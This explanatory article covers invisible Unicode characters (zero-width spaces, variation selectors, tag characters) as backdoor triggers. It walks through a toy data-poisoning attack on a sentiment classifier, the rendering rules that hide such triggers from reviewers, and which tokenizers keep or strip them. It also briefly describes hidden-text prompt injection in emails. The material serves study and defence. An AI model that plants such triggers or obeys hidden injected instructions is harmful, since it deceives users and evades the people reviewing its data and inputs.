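# Zero-width and other invisible Unicode characters as backdoor triggers in language models

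## What is a backdoor trigger, and which Unicode characters are invisible?

A backdoor is behaviour built into a machine-learning model during training that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests do not expose the backdoor. In a language model, the trigger is a pattern in the text, such as a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual construction, or a single character. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes several hundred characters that are usually invisible on screen. A sentence can contain a trigger made of these characters and still look normal to a human reader, even though the characters remain in the stored text.

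Most early work on backdoors dealt with image classifiers. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) studied the attack on text and described why it is harder there. An attacker can put a small square in the corner of an image, which consists of continuous values, and disturb little. Because text consists of discrete symbols, even one added letter can disrupt a sentence, for example by turning "not" into "knot". Earlier attackers had used trigger words such as "cf" and "bb", which anyone who inspects the data will notice. An invisible character is attractive as a trigger because it leaves every visible word unchanged.

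### A backdoor in a toy classifier

Suppose a company has 1,000 correctly labelled film reviews for training a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. An attacker adds copies of 30 of the negative reviews to the training data, each with a zero-width space (U+200B, an invisible character) inserted and its label changed to positive. Adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves is called data poisoning.

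Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples as well as possible. The 30 copies have the same words as reviews labeled "negative" elsewhere in the data, so the words cannot account for the label "positive", but the zero-width space can. If no clean review contains that character, the model can tie it strongly to "positive" without losing accuracy on the other 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues explain trigger words the same way, saying that the model learns a robust link between the trigger and a label because the two consistently occur together. After training, the model labels a scathing review "positive" if it contains a zero-width space. This works only if the character reaches the model, which depends on the tokenizer, the program that turns text into the numbered units a language model reads.

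In the setting that Chen and colleagues consider, the attacker prepares the poisoned dataset but does not control the training or know the model's architecture. The victim may train a model from scratch on the data or fine-tune an existing one (train it further for a particular task).

The toy attack is a dirty-label attack, because the 30 copies carry false labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker would put the character only into reviews that really are positive, so a person checking the labels would find no mistake. Training would then push the model less strongly to rely on the character, because the words already predict the label. Lyu (2025) tested both types of attack in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. He also found that trigger words in backdoored transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, drew attention weights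 away from the other words. These weights govern how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of the rest.

Published attacks use different amounts of poisoned data, and researchers do not all calculate the poisoning rate in the same way. The rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set, which can mean either the clean examples alone or the clean and poisoned examples combined. In the toy case, 30 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean reviews give a rate of 3% (30/1,000) by the first method and 2.9% (30/1,030) by the second. With 500 poisoned examples, the rates would be 50% and 33%.

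### Measuring whether the attack worked

Two figures describe the result. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Write $f$ for the backdoored model, $c$ for the attacker's target label (here "positive"), and $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_m$ for $m$ test reviews with the trigger inserted. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\tilde{x}_i) = c\right]$$

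where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For $n$ ordinary test reviews $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

For example, a backdoored classifier might be tested on 200 reviews that were not in its training data, 100 positive and 100 negative. If it labels 186 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. If the attacker then inserts the zero-width space into the 100 negative reviews and the classifier labels 97 of them positive, the attack success rate is 97%.

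The attack success rate depends heavily on which reviews are tested. A harmless classifier that ignores the trigger character and makes seven mistakes in each class would have a rate of 7% on the 100 negative reviews. On all 200 reviews its rate would be 50%, because it also correctly labels 93 of the positive reviews as positive. The rate is therefore most informative when the test excludes inputs that already belong to the target class and the result is reported alongside an unpoisoned model's result on the same test.

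Clean accuracy must also be compared with a baseline, since 93% is a good result for the attacker only if an unpoisoned classifier does about as well. Chen and colleagues define the preservation of normal behaviour as the share of clean inputs on which the backdoored model and a clean reference model give the same answer. This agreement can differ from accuracy. If two classifiers each get 186 of 200 reviews right but have no errors in common, both are 93% accurate, yet they disagree on 28 reviews, so their agreement is only 86%.

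### Backdoors, prompt injection and hidden code

People also use invisible characters in attacks that involve no backdoor, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input. For example, an email might contain a request, written in invisible characters, to forward the user's other messages, and an assistant that processes the email may act on it. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026), a proposal to the committee that maintains Unicode, warns that invisible characters in places where they have no function can be used for spoofing and "cross-prompt injection attacks".

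Unlike a backdoor, prompt injection exploits the model's general ability to follow instructions and requires no change to its training. The hidden characters in an injection must spell out a message that the model can decode, whereas a backdoor trigger need not mean anything. In the toy case, the zero-width space has no connection with praise for films until the poisoned examples create one. A practical test is to give the same text to an unpoisoned model of the same kind. An injected instruction may well work there too, but a backdoor trigger should have no special effect.

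Invisible characters in source code can also deceive programmers, even when no language model is involved. A programmer reviews the code as it appears on a screen, while a compiler translates the stored characters into something a computer can run. Direction controls, which exist for Arabic and Hebrew, can make the displayed order of characters differ from the stored order, so the programmer may approve a line that does something else when it runs. If a programming language allows invisible characters in names, two names can also look identical even though the compiler treats them as different.

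An invisible mark is a sequence of invisible characters that an author puts into documents to show later that a model was trained on them. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) divide each mark into a cue and a reply. An auditor gives the model the cue and checks whether it produces the reply. As with a backdoor, training on altered text creates a response to a hidden pattern, but here the purpose is to protect the author's rights and the response is a harmless string.

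### How Unicode classifies characters

Unicode gives each character a code point, a number written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. The letter A is U+0041, and the zero-width space is U+200B. Code points range from U+0000 to U+10FFFF, a total of 1,114,112, and many are still unassigned.

Every code point also has properties, which programs consult when they sort, search, break or display text. The General_Category property gives each character's type as a two-letter code. These codes include Lu for capital letters, Zs for spaces of various widths, Cc for control codes, Mn for marks that attach to a preceding character without taking up space, and Cf for format characters, which influence the layout of the text around them. According to the Unicode Consortium (2026), which publishes the standard, the zero-width space was originally in Zs. The Consortium later moved it to Cf to distinguish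 it from true spaces, because its function is to control line breaks. A program that identifies spaces by their category will therefore miss it.

The Unicode property closest to "invisible" is Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, a yes-or-no property separate from the general categories, none of which matches "invisible" exactly. The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* explain that characters such as format controls and variation selectors have no visible shape of their own, and that a program that does not support one of them should display nothing in its place. "Ignorable" refers to this default treatment, but the character remains in the stored text.

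The Consortium derives the property from others by a rule. Such a rule adds and subtracts whole sets of characters, and it often draws on a helper property that exists only to collect the cases that fit no general description. The helper here is Other_Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. In the documentation for version 3.2 of the standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Character Database* gives the rule as follows:

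Other_Default_Ignorable_Code_Point + Cf + Cc + Cs − White_Space

Under this rule, the default-ignorable characters were the helper set plus all format characters, control codes and surrogates (Cs, code points that one encoding of Unicode uses in pairs to represent higher numbers), except for any that count as white space. The control code BEL was therefore default-ignorable in that version, but the tab, also a control code, was excluded as white space.

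The rule has changed since then, and control codes such as BEL are no longer default-ignorable. Many default-ignorable characters are still format characters, but some format characters are excluded, for reasons that *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's core specification, helps explain. Annotation characters separate a note from the text it belongs to. If a program left them out, the note and text would run together and the reader could misunderstand both, so the Consortium does not class them as default-ignorable. The Arabic year sign (U+0601) is also a format character, but it always has a visible form. The combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), which affects sorting and keeps certain accents in order, is default-ignorable although it belongs to category Mn rather than the format characters. Variation selectors, which are also combining characters,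 are default-ignorable too.

The Unicode Consortium publishes the exact set as a list in the data file DerivedCoreProperties.txt. It treats the list as authoritative wherever the list and the rule disagree, and advises programmers to use it instead of working out the set themselves. The list for a given version of Unicode never changes. It also includes code points that have no character yet, because the Consortium reserves ranges for future characters of this type so that existing programs will already draw nothing for them.

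### The families and what they are for

All the characters in the following table are default-ignorable, and all of them have a legitimate purpose.

| Family | Code points | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks a possible word or line break in scripts without visible word spacing, such as Thai, Khmer and Myanmar |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | Keeps neighbouring letters from joining, for instance in Persian; prevents some combined consonant forms in Indic scripts |
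| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | Requests a joined form of neighbouring letters; selects "half-forms" of consonants in Indic scripts |
| Word joiner | U+2060 | Forbids a line break between two characters |
| Byte order mark | U+FEFF | Shows at the start of a file in which order its bytes come; has an older second use as a word joiner |
| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | Marks a place inside a word where a line may break |
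| Direction controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Settle the order of display where left-to-right and right-to-left scripts mix |
| Variation selectors | mainly U+FE00–U+FE0F and U+E0100–U+E01EF | Ask for a particular form of the preceding character, such as the colourful or the plain version of an emoji |
| Tag characters | U+E0001, U+E0020–U+E007F | Mirror ASCII, the basic Latin character set; once meant for labelling the language of a text, now in use for some flag emoji |

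Several of the names are easy to confuse. A word joiner prevents a line break, as in the Unicode Consortium's example of placing one before the plus sign in "base+delta", while a zero-width joiner affects whether letters connect. Neither has the other's effect. U+FEFF has two functions because, until Unicode 3.2, it was the only character that could serve as a word joiner, and programs still have to support that use in old texts.

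A variation selector changes how the character before it is displayed only if the Unicode Consortium has listed that pair. For example, U+FE0F after the number sign "#" specifies its emoji form. In unlisted pairs, the selector has no visible effect. Tag characters are unusual because they correspond one to one to ordinary letters, digits and punctuation, so they can spell out a whole English sentence. This makes them suited to prompt injection, where the hidden text has to carry a message.

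These ordinary uses also limit how well a character serves as a trigger. According to Chen and colleagues, a good trigger should overlap as little as possible with clean data. A zero-width space is rare in English film reviews, but Thai reviews may legitimately contain it, and a classifier with the toy backdoor would label those reviews positive. A lone U+FE0F would be a worse trigger because it accompanies many emoji. A sequence of several invisible characters that has no function in any script is much less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. The legitimate uses also make defense harder, because removing the characters wholesale can damage Persian or Indic text and break emoji.

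### Control codes, and why no list is final

Some characters that are not default-ignorable can also be invisible. Unicode inherited 65 control codes from older standards, at U+0000–U+001F, U+007F and U+0080–U+009F. They date from when computers sent commands to a terminal or printer in the same stream as the text. BEL (U+0007) rang a bell, and ENQ (U+0005) was a request for a response from the other machine. The Unicode Consortium defines the meaning of only a few, such as the tab and the line feed, and leaves the others to the application. Many programs show nothing for BEL, though others print a box or a code. BEL is not default-ignorable, so a filter that checks only for that property would let it through.

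Chen and colleagues identified 24 zero-width Unicode characters and 31 ASCII control characters as possible triggers. They excluded NUL (U+0000) because some Python functions could not read it. For their invisible marks, Li and colleagues used an alphabet of 121 characters, selected because they do not show and do not disturb the formatting. The counts differ because each group picked the characters that suited its purpose.

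Whether a character is invisible also depends on its surroundings. A Unicode Consortium discussion paper for public review gives the example of "therapist" with a soft hyphen after "ther". The reader sees only "therapist" in the middle of a line, but a hyphen can appear if the line breaks at that point. The zero-width non-joiner is also invisible between most Latin letters, but it leaves a visible gap between two Arabic letters that would normally connect. Even the zero-width space can gain width, because a program that stretches a line to fill the column by adding space between letters may add some there too.

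The same character can also have different widths in different programs. A patch on the Sourceware mailing list for glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use, sets the width of default-ignorable characters to zero columns, except for the soft hyphen, which gets one, and the Korean filler character U+115F, which gets two. On a system that uses these values, either character can leave a gap in a terminal window while the same text shows no gap in a web browser.

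## Why does display software draw nothing for these characters?

A computer stores text as a series of code points but draws it with glyphs, the shapes in a font. Code points and glyphs do not match one to one. An Arabic letter has different glyphs for different positions in a word, and a font may have a single glyph for a letter and its accent. Software therefore has to decide which glyphs to draw, in what order and where. Most invisible characters affect these decisions but have no shape of their own.

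### From stored text to the screen

*Text Rendering Hates You*, an essay for programmers, sketches a typical process in five steps:

1. Styling: the program reads any formatting, such as bold, and looks for a font.
2. Layout: it breaks the text into lines.
3. Shaping: it chooses the glyphs for each line and computes their positions.
4. Rasterisation: it turns the glyphs into pixels.
5. Composition: it copies the pixels to the right places on the screen.

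In practice the steps depend on one another. Most fonts cover only certain scripts, so a program has to try other fonts when the first has no glyph for a character. It also has to shape the text to measure its width before it can determine where a line is full.

Invisible characters act before the program draws any pixels:

| Characters | What they influence | When a reader may notice them |
|---|---|---|
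| Direction controls | Order of the text within a line | They change the order of neighbouring text |
| Zero-width space, soft hyphen | Line breaking | A line ends at that point |
| Word joiner, U+FEFF inside a text | Line breaking | A line would otherwise have ended there |
| Variation selectors | Choice of glyph for the preceding character | The font has the requested variant |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Shaping of the neighbouring characters | The neighbours can join or combine |
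| Tag characters | Shaping of some flag emoji | The font has a flag for the whole sequence |

Suppose a stored review contains the word "plot" followed by a zero-width space. During layout, the zero-width space allows the program to end the line after the "t". If the line doesn't end there, the character has no further function, but it is still in the string that goes to the shaping software. That software has to produce something for it, and the Unicode standard recommends that the result be invisible.

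### The reason for the rule

The Unicode Consortium distinguishes normal rendering, in which a program supports a character, from fallback rendering, in which it does not. The fallback for an ordinary letter should be visible, because a reader who saw nothing would think the text contained no letter there. For example, a program that cannot draw the Devanagari letter ka (U+0915) should show a box or another substitute.

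A zero-width joiner is different because it is invisible even in software that supports it. It only affects how the characters around it are displayed. If a program that doesn't support it drew a box, the box would not restore the missing effect and would put an unintended mark in the middle of a word. If the program draws nothing, the letters may join incorrectly, but the reader can usually still make out the word.

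The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* makes three recommendations based on this reasoning for characters that a program does not support. White space should appear as a blank with some width. Default-ignorable characters should have no visible shape and no width. All other characters should get a substitute glyph, preferably one that shows something about the missing character, such as its script or hexadecimal code.

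The rule puts readable text ahead of showing every character. For control codes and private-use characters (code points whose meaning users agree among themselves), the Unicode Consortium instead recommends a visible substitute when a program can neither interpret nor display them. It cites security, because the reader then knows that something is there. The same concern applies to a hidden backdoor trigger, but showing a box for every unsupported joiner would make many legitimate texts harder to read. These guidelines are not binding, so an application can follow the rule and still offer a mode that reveals the characters.

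Many of the code points under this rule are still unassigned. All 4,096 code points in the range U+E0000–U+E0FFF, which includes the tag characters and most variation selectors, are default-ignorable, but Unicode 14.0 assigns characters to only 337 of them. A trigger could therefore contain an unassigned code point, and software that followed the rule would still draw nothing.

### How HarfBuzz hides them

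HarfBuzz is an open-source shaping engine that Firefox, Chrome and Android use. A program gives it a string, a font, and the text's script, language and direction, and HarfBuzz returns a list of glyphs with their positions. Its code from May 2024 processes default-ignorable characters in three stages.

HarfBuzz first maps characters to glyphs and applies the font's rules for replacing them, for example with joined forms. The joiners are still present at this stage and can influence the result. To position the glyphs, HarfBuzz then looks up each one's advance width, the distance from its starting point to that of the next glyph, and applies the font's adjustments. Next, it sets the advance width of every remaining default-ignorable character to zero. Finally, it replaces the glyphs of these characters with the font's glyph for an ordinary space, or deletes them from the output if the font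 has no space glyph.

For "plot" with a zero-width space at the end, the output normally contains five glyphs: the four letters and a blank of zero width. The next visible character therefore starts where it would have without the zero-width space. HarfBuzz's developers took this method from Uniscribe, Microsoft's older shaping engine, according to the note to their change, *Replace zerowidth invisible chars with a zero-advance space glyph*.

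HarfBuzz changes only its list of glyphs, and the application keeps the original string. Each glyph in the output has a number that links it to a position in that string. An application can therefore save, copy or send the zero-width space without displaying it.

A program can change the default in several ways, which HarfBuzz's *hb-buffer* reference page sets out:

- The option HB_BUFFER_FLAG_PRESERVE_DEFAULT_IGNORABLES makes HarfBuzz use the font's own glyphs for these characters and skip the hiding. According to HarfBuzz's *Setting buffer properties*, this can help with troubleshooting.
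- HB_BUFFER_FLAG_REMOVE_DEFAULT_IGNORABLES deletes the characters from the glyph list altogether. If a program sets both options, the one that preserves them takes precedence.
- The "invisible glyph" setting replaces the space with another glyph. A program could choose a visible mark, but the code would still give it zero width, so the next letter would start at the same point and could overlap it.
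- Since version 10.0.0, a program can ask HarfBuzz to keep a glyph for a variation selector that the font does not support. By default, HarfBuzz removes such a selector during shaping.

The last option exists because HarfBuzz handles variation selectors differently from joiners and soft hyphens. A font can assign a glyph to a character and selector as a pair, so HarfBuzz can process both when it first maps characters to glyphs. Esfahbod (2013) explains in *please remove U+115F U+1160 from default_ignorable* that selectors disappear during this mapping, while joiners and soft hyphens remain until a later stage. During development, Kew warned in *handling of variation selectors* (Kew and Esfahbod, 2013) that a selector without a matching pair would usually map to the font's missing-glyph symbol and appear as a box, and that it could also prevent the font's rules from applying to the surrounding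 letters. An unsupported selector is therefore invisible only because the software specifically hides it.

HarfBuzz hides most default-ignorable characters, but not all of them. In the source file that defines which ones to hide, Esfahbod and Lortie make an exception for four Korean filler characters (U+115F, U+1160, U+3164 and U+FFA0) because Uniscribe gave them ordinary glyphs with width, and font designers built their fonts to match. The code also leaves out four shorthand controls, U+1BCA0–U+1BCA3, although they appear in the Unicode list that the programmers copied into the file.

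### When an invisible character shows itself

A font may have its own glyph for an invisible character, such as a dashed box with an abbreviation inside. Font designers include these glyphs for display modes that reveal hidden characters. With HarfBuzz's default settings, the hiding stage normally replaces such a glyph, so the reader doesn't see it. A simpler rendering system that does no hiding displays whatever glyph the font contains, so the Unicode Consortium advises designers of fonts for such systems to use an empty, zero-width glyph.

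Other exceptions occur when the character does its intended job of changing how neighboring letters are drawn. A zero-width joiner between two Latin x's has no visible effect, because the letters neither connect nor have a combined form. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the consonants ka and ssa often merge into one shape when a sign between them removes the first consonant's vowel. A zero-width non-joiner after that sign keeps the consonants apart and leaves the sign visible. A joiner in the same place signals the software to draw a half-form of ka. A reader of Hindi could notice either change.

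Only some invisible characters, such as the non-joiner, separate connected Arabic letters. According to the Unicode Consortium, software should ignore the zero-width space, the word joiner and the combining grapheme joiner when it decides which letters connect. Any of these three can therefore appear inside an Arabic word without changing the shape of its letters.

Direction controls vary in how visibly they change text. A left-to-right mark (U+200E) in the middle of an English sentence has no visible effect because the text already runs left to right. A right-to-left override (U+202E) before "plot" reverses the displayed letters to "tolp". According to the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling*, most of the 256 variation selectors have no visible effect in almost any context.

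A zero-width space can have a visible effect at the end of a line. If there is one inside "cinematography", a program may split the word there across two lines without adding a hyphen. The reader sees this only if the line happens to break at that point, and the split may disappear when the window is wider.

An invisible character can also disrupt a sequence whose parts must be adjacent. If a zero-width space separates a letter from a combining accent, the accent has no letter to attach to. The display may show a dotted circle as a stand-in, which HarfBuzz normally inserts for such broken sequences. Fractions can also break. When HarfBuzz finds the fraction slash (U+2044), it collects the unbroken run of digits on each side so that a suitable font can draw them as a small numerator and denominator. If a zero-width space separates the last two digits of "11⁄12", the run on the right stops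 after the "1", and the final "2" appears at full size beside the fraction "11⁄1".

To stay hidden, an attacker can avoid all these places by putting a zero-width space between two ordinary English words, where it connects no letters, reorders no text and separates no accent from its letter. If it comes just before a normal space, it also adds no new place for a line to break.

### What a reviewer of training data sees

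A set of film reviews might contain the sentence "The plot is dull." twice, the second time with a zero-width space after "plot". The first version has 17 characters and the second has 18. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text, they take up 17 and 20 bytes, because the zero-width space needs three. A program that compares them exactly will find the difference. On a screen that follows the standard's rule, they look the same, so even a careful reader can't tell them apart.

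Selecting text, searching it and moving the cursor through it also do little to reveal these characters. Selecting an ordinary space highlights a gap, but a zero-width character has no width to highlight. The Unicode Consortium advises that searching and sorting ignore most format controls, since users expect a word to match whether or not it contains them. A search for "plot is dull" in a program that follows this advice will find both sentences without distinguishing them. Moving the cursor may reveal a zero-width space, because some editors need an extra key press to pass it. But a variation selector belongs to the same unit as the letter before it, so the cursor normally passes both in one step.

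Visual review can still reveal the false labels in a dirty-label attack. A person who reads the 30 relabelled reviews in the toy case may notice that the labels are wrong, but would probably take them for ordinary mistakes because nothing on the screen connects the reviews. A clean-label attack has no false labels to notice.

A reviewer can see the trigger only if the software departs from its normal display. The Consortium suggests a "Show Hidden" mode, which could mark misplaced or ineffective characters, such as the second of two adjacent joiners. Hudson proposes a similar approach for variation selectors in *Does a rendering system know if a variation selector requested glyph is* (2024). An application would look for each selector, check whether the font has a glyph for the selector and the character before it, and highlight the pairs without one. A mode that marks only misplaced characters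 needs a precise definition of "misplaced". In March 2026, Freytag and colleagues recommended that the Consortium add a formal definition of misplaced default-ignorable code points to Unicode 18.0.

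## What does a language model receive when text contains invisible characters?

HarfBuzz hides the zero-width space from a reader, but the character is still in the stored string, and a program gives a language model that string, not the rendered text. The tokenizer splits the string into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary and passes on each token's number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or one byte of a character. The model looks up a vector for each number, a row of values it learned during training, and calculates only with these vectors from then on.

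Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* that changing the numbers a tokenizer produces can change a model's answer, even when the model's parameters stay the same. They tampered with the tokenizer of a sentiment classifier. For a sentence about one of the "most unpopular presidents", the altered tokenizer produced the number 2759 instead of 19657, and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. An invisible character can also change the numbers without changing the displayed text, but only if the tokenizer does not remove it first.

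Most tokenizers first normalise the text, rewriting it so that equivalent character sequences become identical. They then split it into pieces such as words and match these pieces against the vocabulary. An invisible character can disappear during normalisation, cut a word in two during splitting, or produce tokens of its own during matching.

### The bytes of an invisible character

A file stores text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 that programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits. UTF-8 uses one byte for an ASCII character and two to four for any other. The Unicode Consortium specifies how to spread the binary digits (bits) of a code point over these bytes. For code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF, the first byte starts with 1110 and holds four bits of the code point, and two more bytes start with 10 and hold six bits each. From U+10000 upwards, the first byte starts with 11110 and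 holds three bits, and three more bytes start with 10 and hold six bits each.

| Character | Binary digits in groups | With the UTF-8 prefixes | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, U+200B | 0010 / 000000 / 001011 | 11100010 10000000 10001011 | E2 80 8B |
| Variation selector, U+E0100 | 011 / 100000 / 000100 / 000000 | 11110011 10100000 10000100 10000000 | F3 A0 84 80 |

UTF-8 encodes every invisible character as its own byte sequence, just as it does visible characters, so a program can always recover the exact characters from the bytes.

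The zero-width joiner (E2 80 8D) and non-joiner (E2 80 8C) differ from the zero-width space only in the last byte. So do some frequently used punctuation marks, such as the curly apostrophe (E2 80 99) and the em dash (E2 80 94). The first two bytes of a zero-width space are therefore common in ordinary English text, which affects how some tokenizers divide the character.

### What the normalisation forms change

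Unicode can often encode the same text in more than one way. For example, "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes four standard ways to remove such differences, including NFC and NFKC.

NFC takes composite characters apart, puts their accents into a fixed order and recombines them where it can. It equates only sequences that should always look and behave the same. NFKC works the same way but also replaces characters with looser equivalents. For example, it turns the single character "ﬁ" into the letters "f" and "i", and a no-break space into an ordinary space.

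Neither form removes invisible characters. Both replace a character only where Unicode defines an equivalent for it, and the zero-width space, the joiners, the variation selectors and the tag characters have none. NFKC does replace two of the Korean fillers, U+3164 and U+FFA0, but with another filler, U+1160.

NFC normalisation joins an "e" and a combining acute accent directly after it into one code point, "é". A zero-width space between them prevents this, leaving three code points instead of one.

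NFKC_Casefold is a separate operation for case-insensitive comparison of identifiers, such as variable names in a program. It removes case differences, applies the NFKC replacements, deletes every default-ignorable character, and then converts the result to NFC.

| Input | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "e" + combining accent | é | é | é |
| Ligature "ﬁ" | unchanged | f + i | f + i |
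| No-break space | unchanged | ordinary space | ordinary space |
| Zero-width space, U+200B | unchanged | unchanged | deleted |
| Variation selector, U+E0100 | unchanged | unchanged | deleted |
| BEL, U+0007 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

BEL survives all three because it is not default-ignorable. The Unicode Consortium reserves the right to change which characters are default-ignorable in later versions, and it guarantees stable NFKC_Casefold results only for strings of characters allowed in identifiers. Applying NFKC_Casefold to all text before tokenization would also convert the model's input to lowercase.

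### BERT deletes format characters

The tokenizer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, cleans text before splitting it. In *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a code library from the AI company Hugging Face, this step removes control characters and replaces every kind of white space with an ordinary space. BERT's original code treats both control codes (Cc) and format characters (Cf) as control characters, except for the tab and line breaks, which it treats as white space. It therefore deletes the zero-width space, the joiners, the direction controls and the tag characters, so a trigger made only of these characters never reaches the model.

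Variation selectors pass this step because they belong to category Mn, like combining accents. A second step removes them in the "uncased" versions of BERT, which ignore capitals and accents. nishio's *Why Google Bert's tokenizer can get muddled sounds* shows the code, which splits characters apart with NFD (NFC without the recombination) and then discards everything in category Mn. This turns "é" into "e" and, as a side effect, deletes variation selectors. It also damages Japanese, where a small mark in the same category distinguishes some syllables. In nishio's example, *moderu* ("model") becomes *moteru*. The "cased" versions normally skip this second step, so they keep variation selectors.

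TensorFlow's *text.FastBertNormalizer* replaces control characters with spaces instead of deleting them. If it treats format characters as control characters, as BERT's original code does, a zero-width space inside "dull" splits it into two words, "du" and "ll".

The invisible character is then gone, but the odd split remains, and a classifier could learn that split as a trigger. Typing an ordinary space at the same point would activate the same backdoor. A zero-width space next to an ordinary space would have no effect on the tokens, because BERT's tokenizer treats consecutive white space characters as a single gap.

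### SentencePiece depends on its settings

SentencePiece, an open-source tokenizer from Google, lets each model's developer choose a normalisation rule. Its documentation page *Use custom normalization rule* lists five ready-made rules. The default, nmt_nfkc, is a variant of NFKC with additional rules for spaces, and "identity" leaves the text as it is.

A third SentencePiece rule, nfkc_cf, has a misleading name. The documentation describes it as NFKC with case folding, but Unicode's similarly named NFKC_Casefold also deletes default-ignorable characters. A developer who wants nfkc_cf to remove invisible characters would need to test whether it does.

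The additional rules in nmt_nfkc come from neural machine translation (NMT). Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes equivalent rules that remove control characters, normalise white space and replace certain other characters. Unity's *Class NmtNormalizer* describes a version for its game engine that replaces those other characters with an ordinary space. If such a rule covers the zero-width space, one inside a word would split the word, as in TensorFlow's version of BERT's cleaning step.

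Developers can also write their own rules in a table that maps one sequence of code points to another. SentencePiece deletes a sequence if its target is empty, so a single row that maps U+200B to nothing would remove every zero-width space.

SentencePiece saves the normalization rule in the model file and applies it to both the training data and later inputs. If the rule deletes a character, that character cannot become a trigger through data poisoning, because SentencePiece removes it from the poisoned examples before the model trains on them. The toy attack would then contain only 30 wrongly labelled reviews with nothing unusual in common.

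### Unknown-word tokens and byte tokens

A character that survives normalisation still needs a match in the vocabulary, which developers build automatically from large collections of text. Huang and colleagues explain that two common methods, byte-pair encoding (BPE) and BERT's WordPiece, choose vocabulary units by frequency, while a third, Unigram, uses a probabilistic model. Many invisible characters are too rare to get their own entry under any of these methods.

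Older tokenizers use an unknown-word token for anything that isn't in their vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer replaces a whole word with this token if any part of the word has no match, so one variation selector can remove an ordinary word from the model's input. A SentencePiece tokenizer with an unknown-word token replaces only the unmatched character.

Either way, the model's input does not identify the original character. A classifier could still learn to associate the unknown-word token with "positive", but then a rare Chinese character or an unfamiliar emoji might trigger the backdoor too.

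SentencePiece also offers an option called byte fallback, which adds a token to the vocabulary for each of the 256 possible bytes. SentencePiece then encodes a character that has no token of its own as the tokens for its UTF-8 bytes. The model receives more tokens, but they identify the character exactly.

Byte-level BPE starts with a vocabulary of the 256 single bytes. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text and adds the joined pair as a new token, until the vocabulary is large enough. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while a rare character remains a series of smaller ones. Because all text consists of bytes, the tokenizer never needs an unknown-word token.

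A toy vocabulary contains "du", "ll" and "dull" but has no entry for either of the two invisible characters. Its byte-level version also has a single token for the bytes E2 80, a pair that is common because curly apostrophes and dashes start with it. The next table gives the tokens for "dull" when one of the invisible characters stands between "du" and "ll".

| Tokenizer design | With U+200B | With U+E0100 |
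|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | dull | dull |
| BERT, cased | dull | unknown word |
| SentencePiece without normalisation or byte fallback | du · unknown · ll | du · unknown · ll |
| SentencePiece without normalisation, with byte fallback | du · E2 · 80 · 8B · ll | du · F3 · A0 · 84 · 80 · ll |
| Byte-level BPE | du · E2 80 · 8B · ll | du · F3 · A0 · 84 · 80 · ll |

All five tokenizer designs turn the unaltered word into the single token "dull". When the word contains a zero-width space, the byte-level tokenizer produces four tokens, and the model receives the word only in fragments. This can change the model's answer even if the model has no backdoor.

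The position of the character affects how the text is tokenized. If the zero-width space comes after the word "dull", the byte-level tokens are "dull", E2 80 and 8B, so the word stays intact and the trigger is in separate tokens after it.

Byte tokens can also reveal an invisible character when a model generates only part of it. If the model produces the token for E2 80 and then an ordinary letter instead of 8B, the two bytes are an incomplete character. Software that follows a practice described by the Unicode Consortium replaces them with one replacement character (U+FFFD), which most fonts draw as a question mark in a black diamond.

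### A test of ten tokenizers

Li and colleagues tested real tokenizers in their work on invisible marks. They started with the 235 code points in Unicode's Control and Format categories and displayed each in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 were invisible and did not disturb the layout. Variation selectors, such as U+E0100, are in neither category, so the test did not include them.

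They first ran each character alone through each tokenizer to check that it produced at least one token. They then inserted the character between the letter "A" and a space and counted the additional tokens. The table shows how many of the 130 characters fell into each group.

| Tokenizer | No extra token | One | Two or three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and Flan-T5-small (same counts for each) | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 |
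| RoBERTa, OPT and GPT-Neo (same counts for each) | 0 | 2 | 33 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 11 | 14 | 105 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0 | 1 | 24 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 | 29 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (one tokenizer) | 0 | 4 | 126 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 11 | 55 | 64 |

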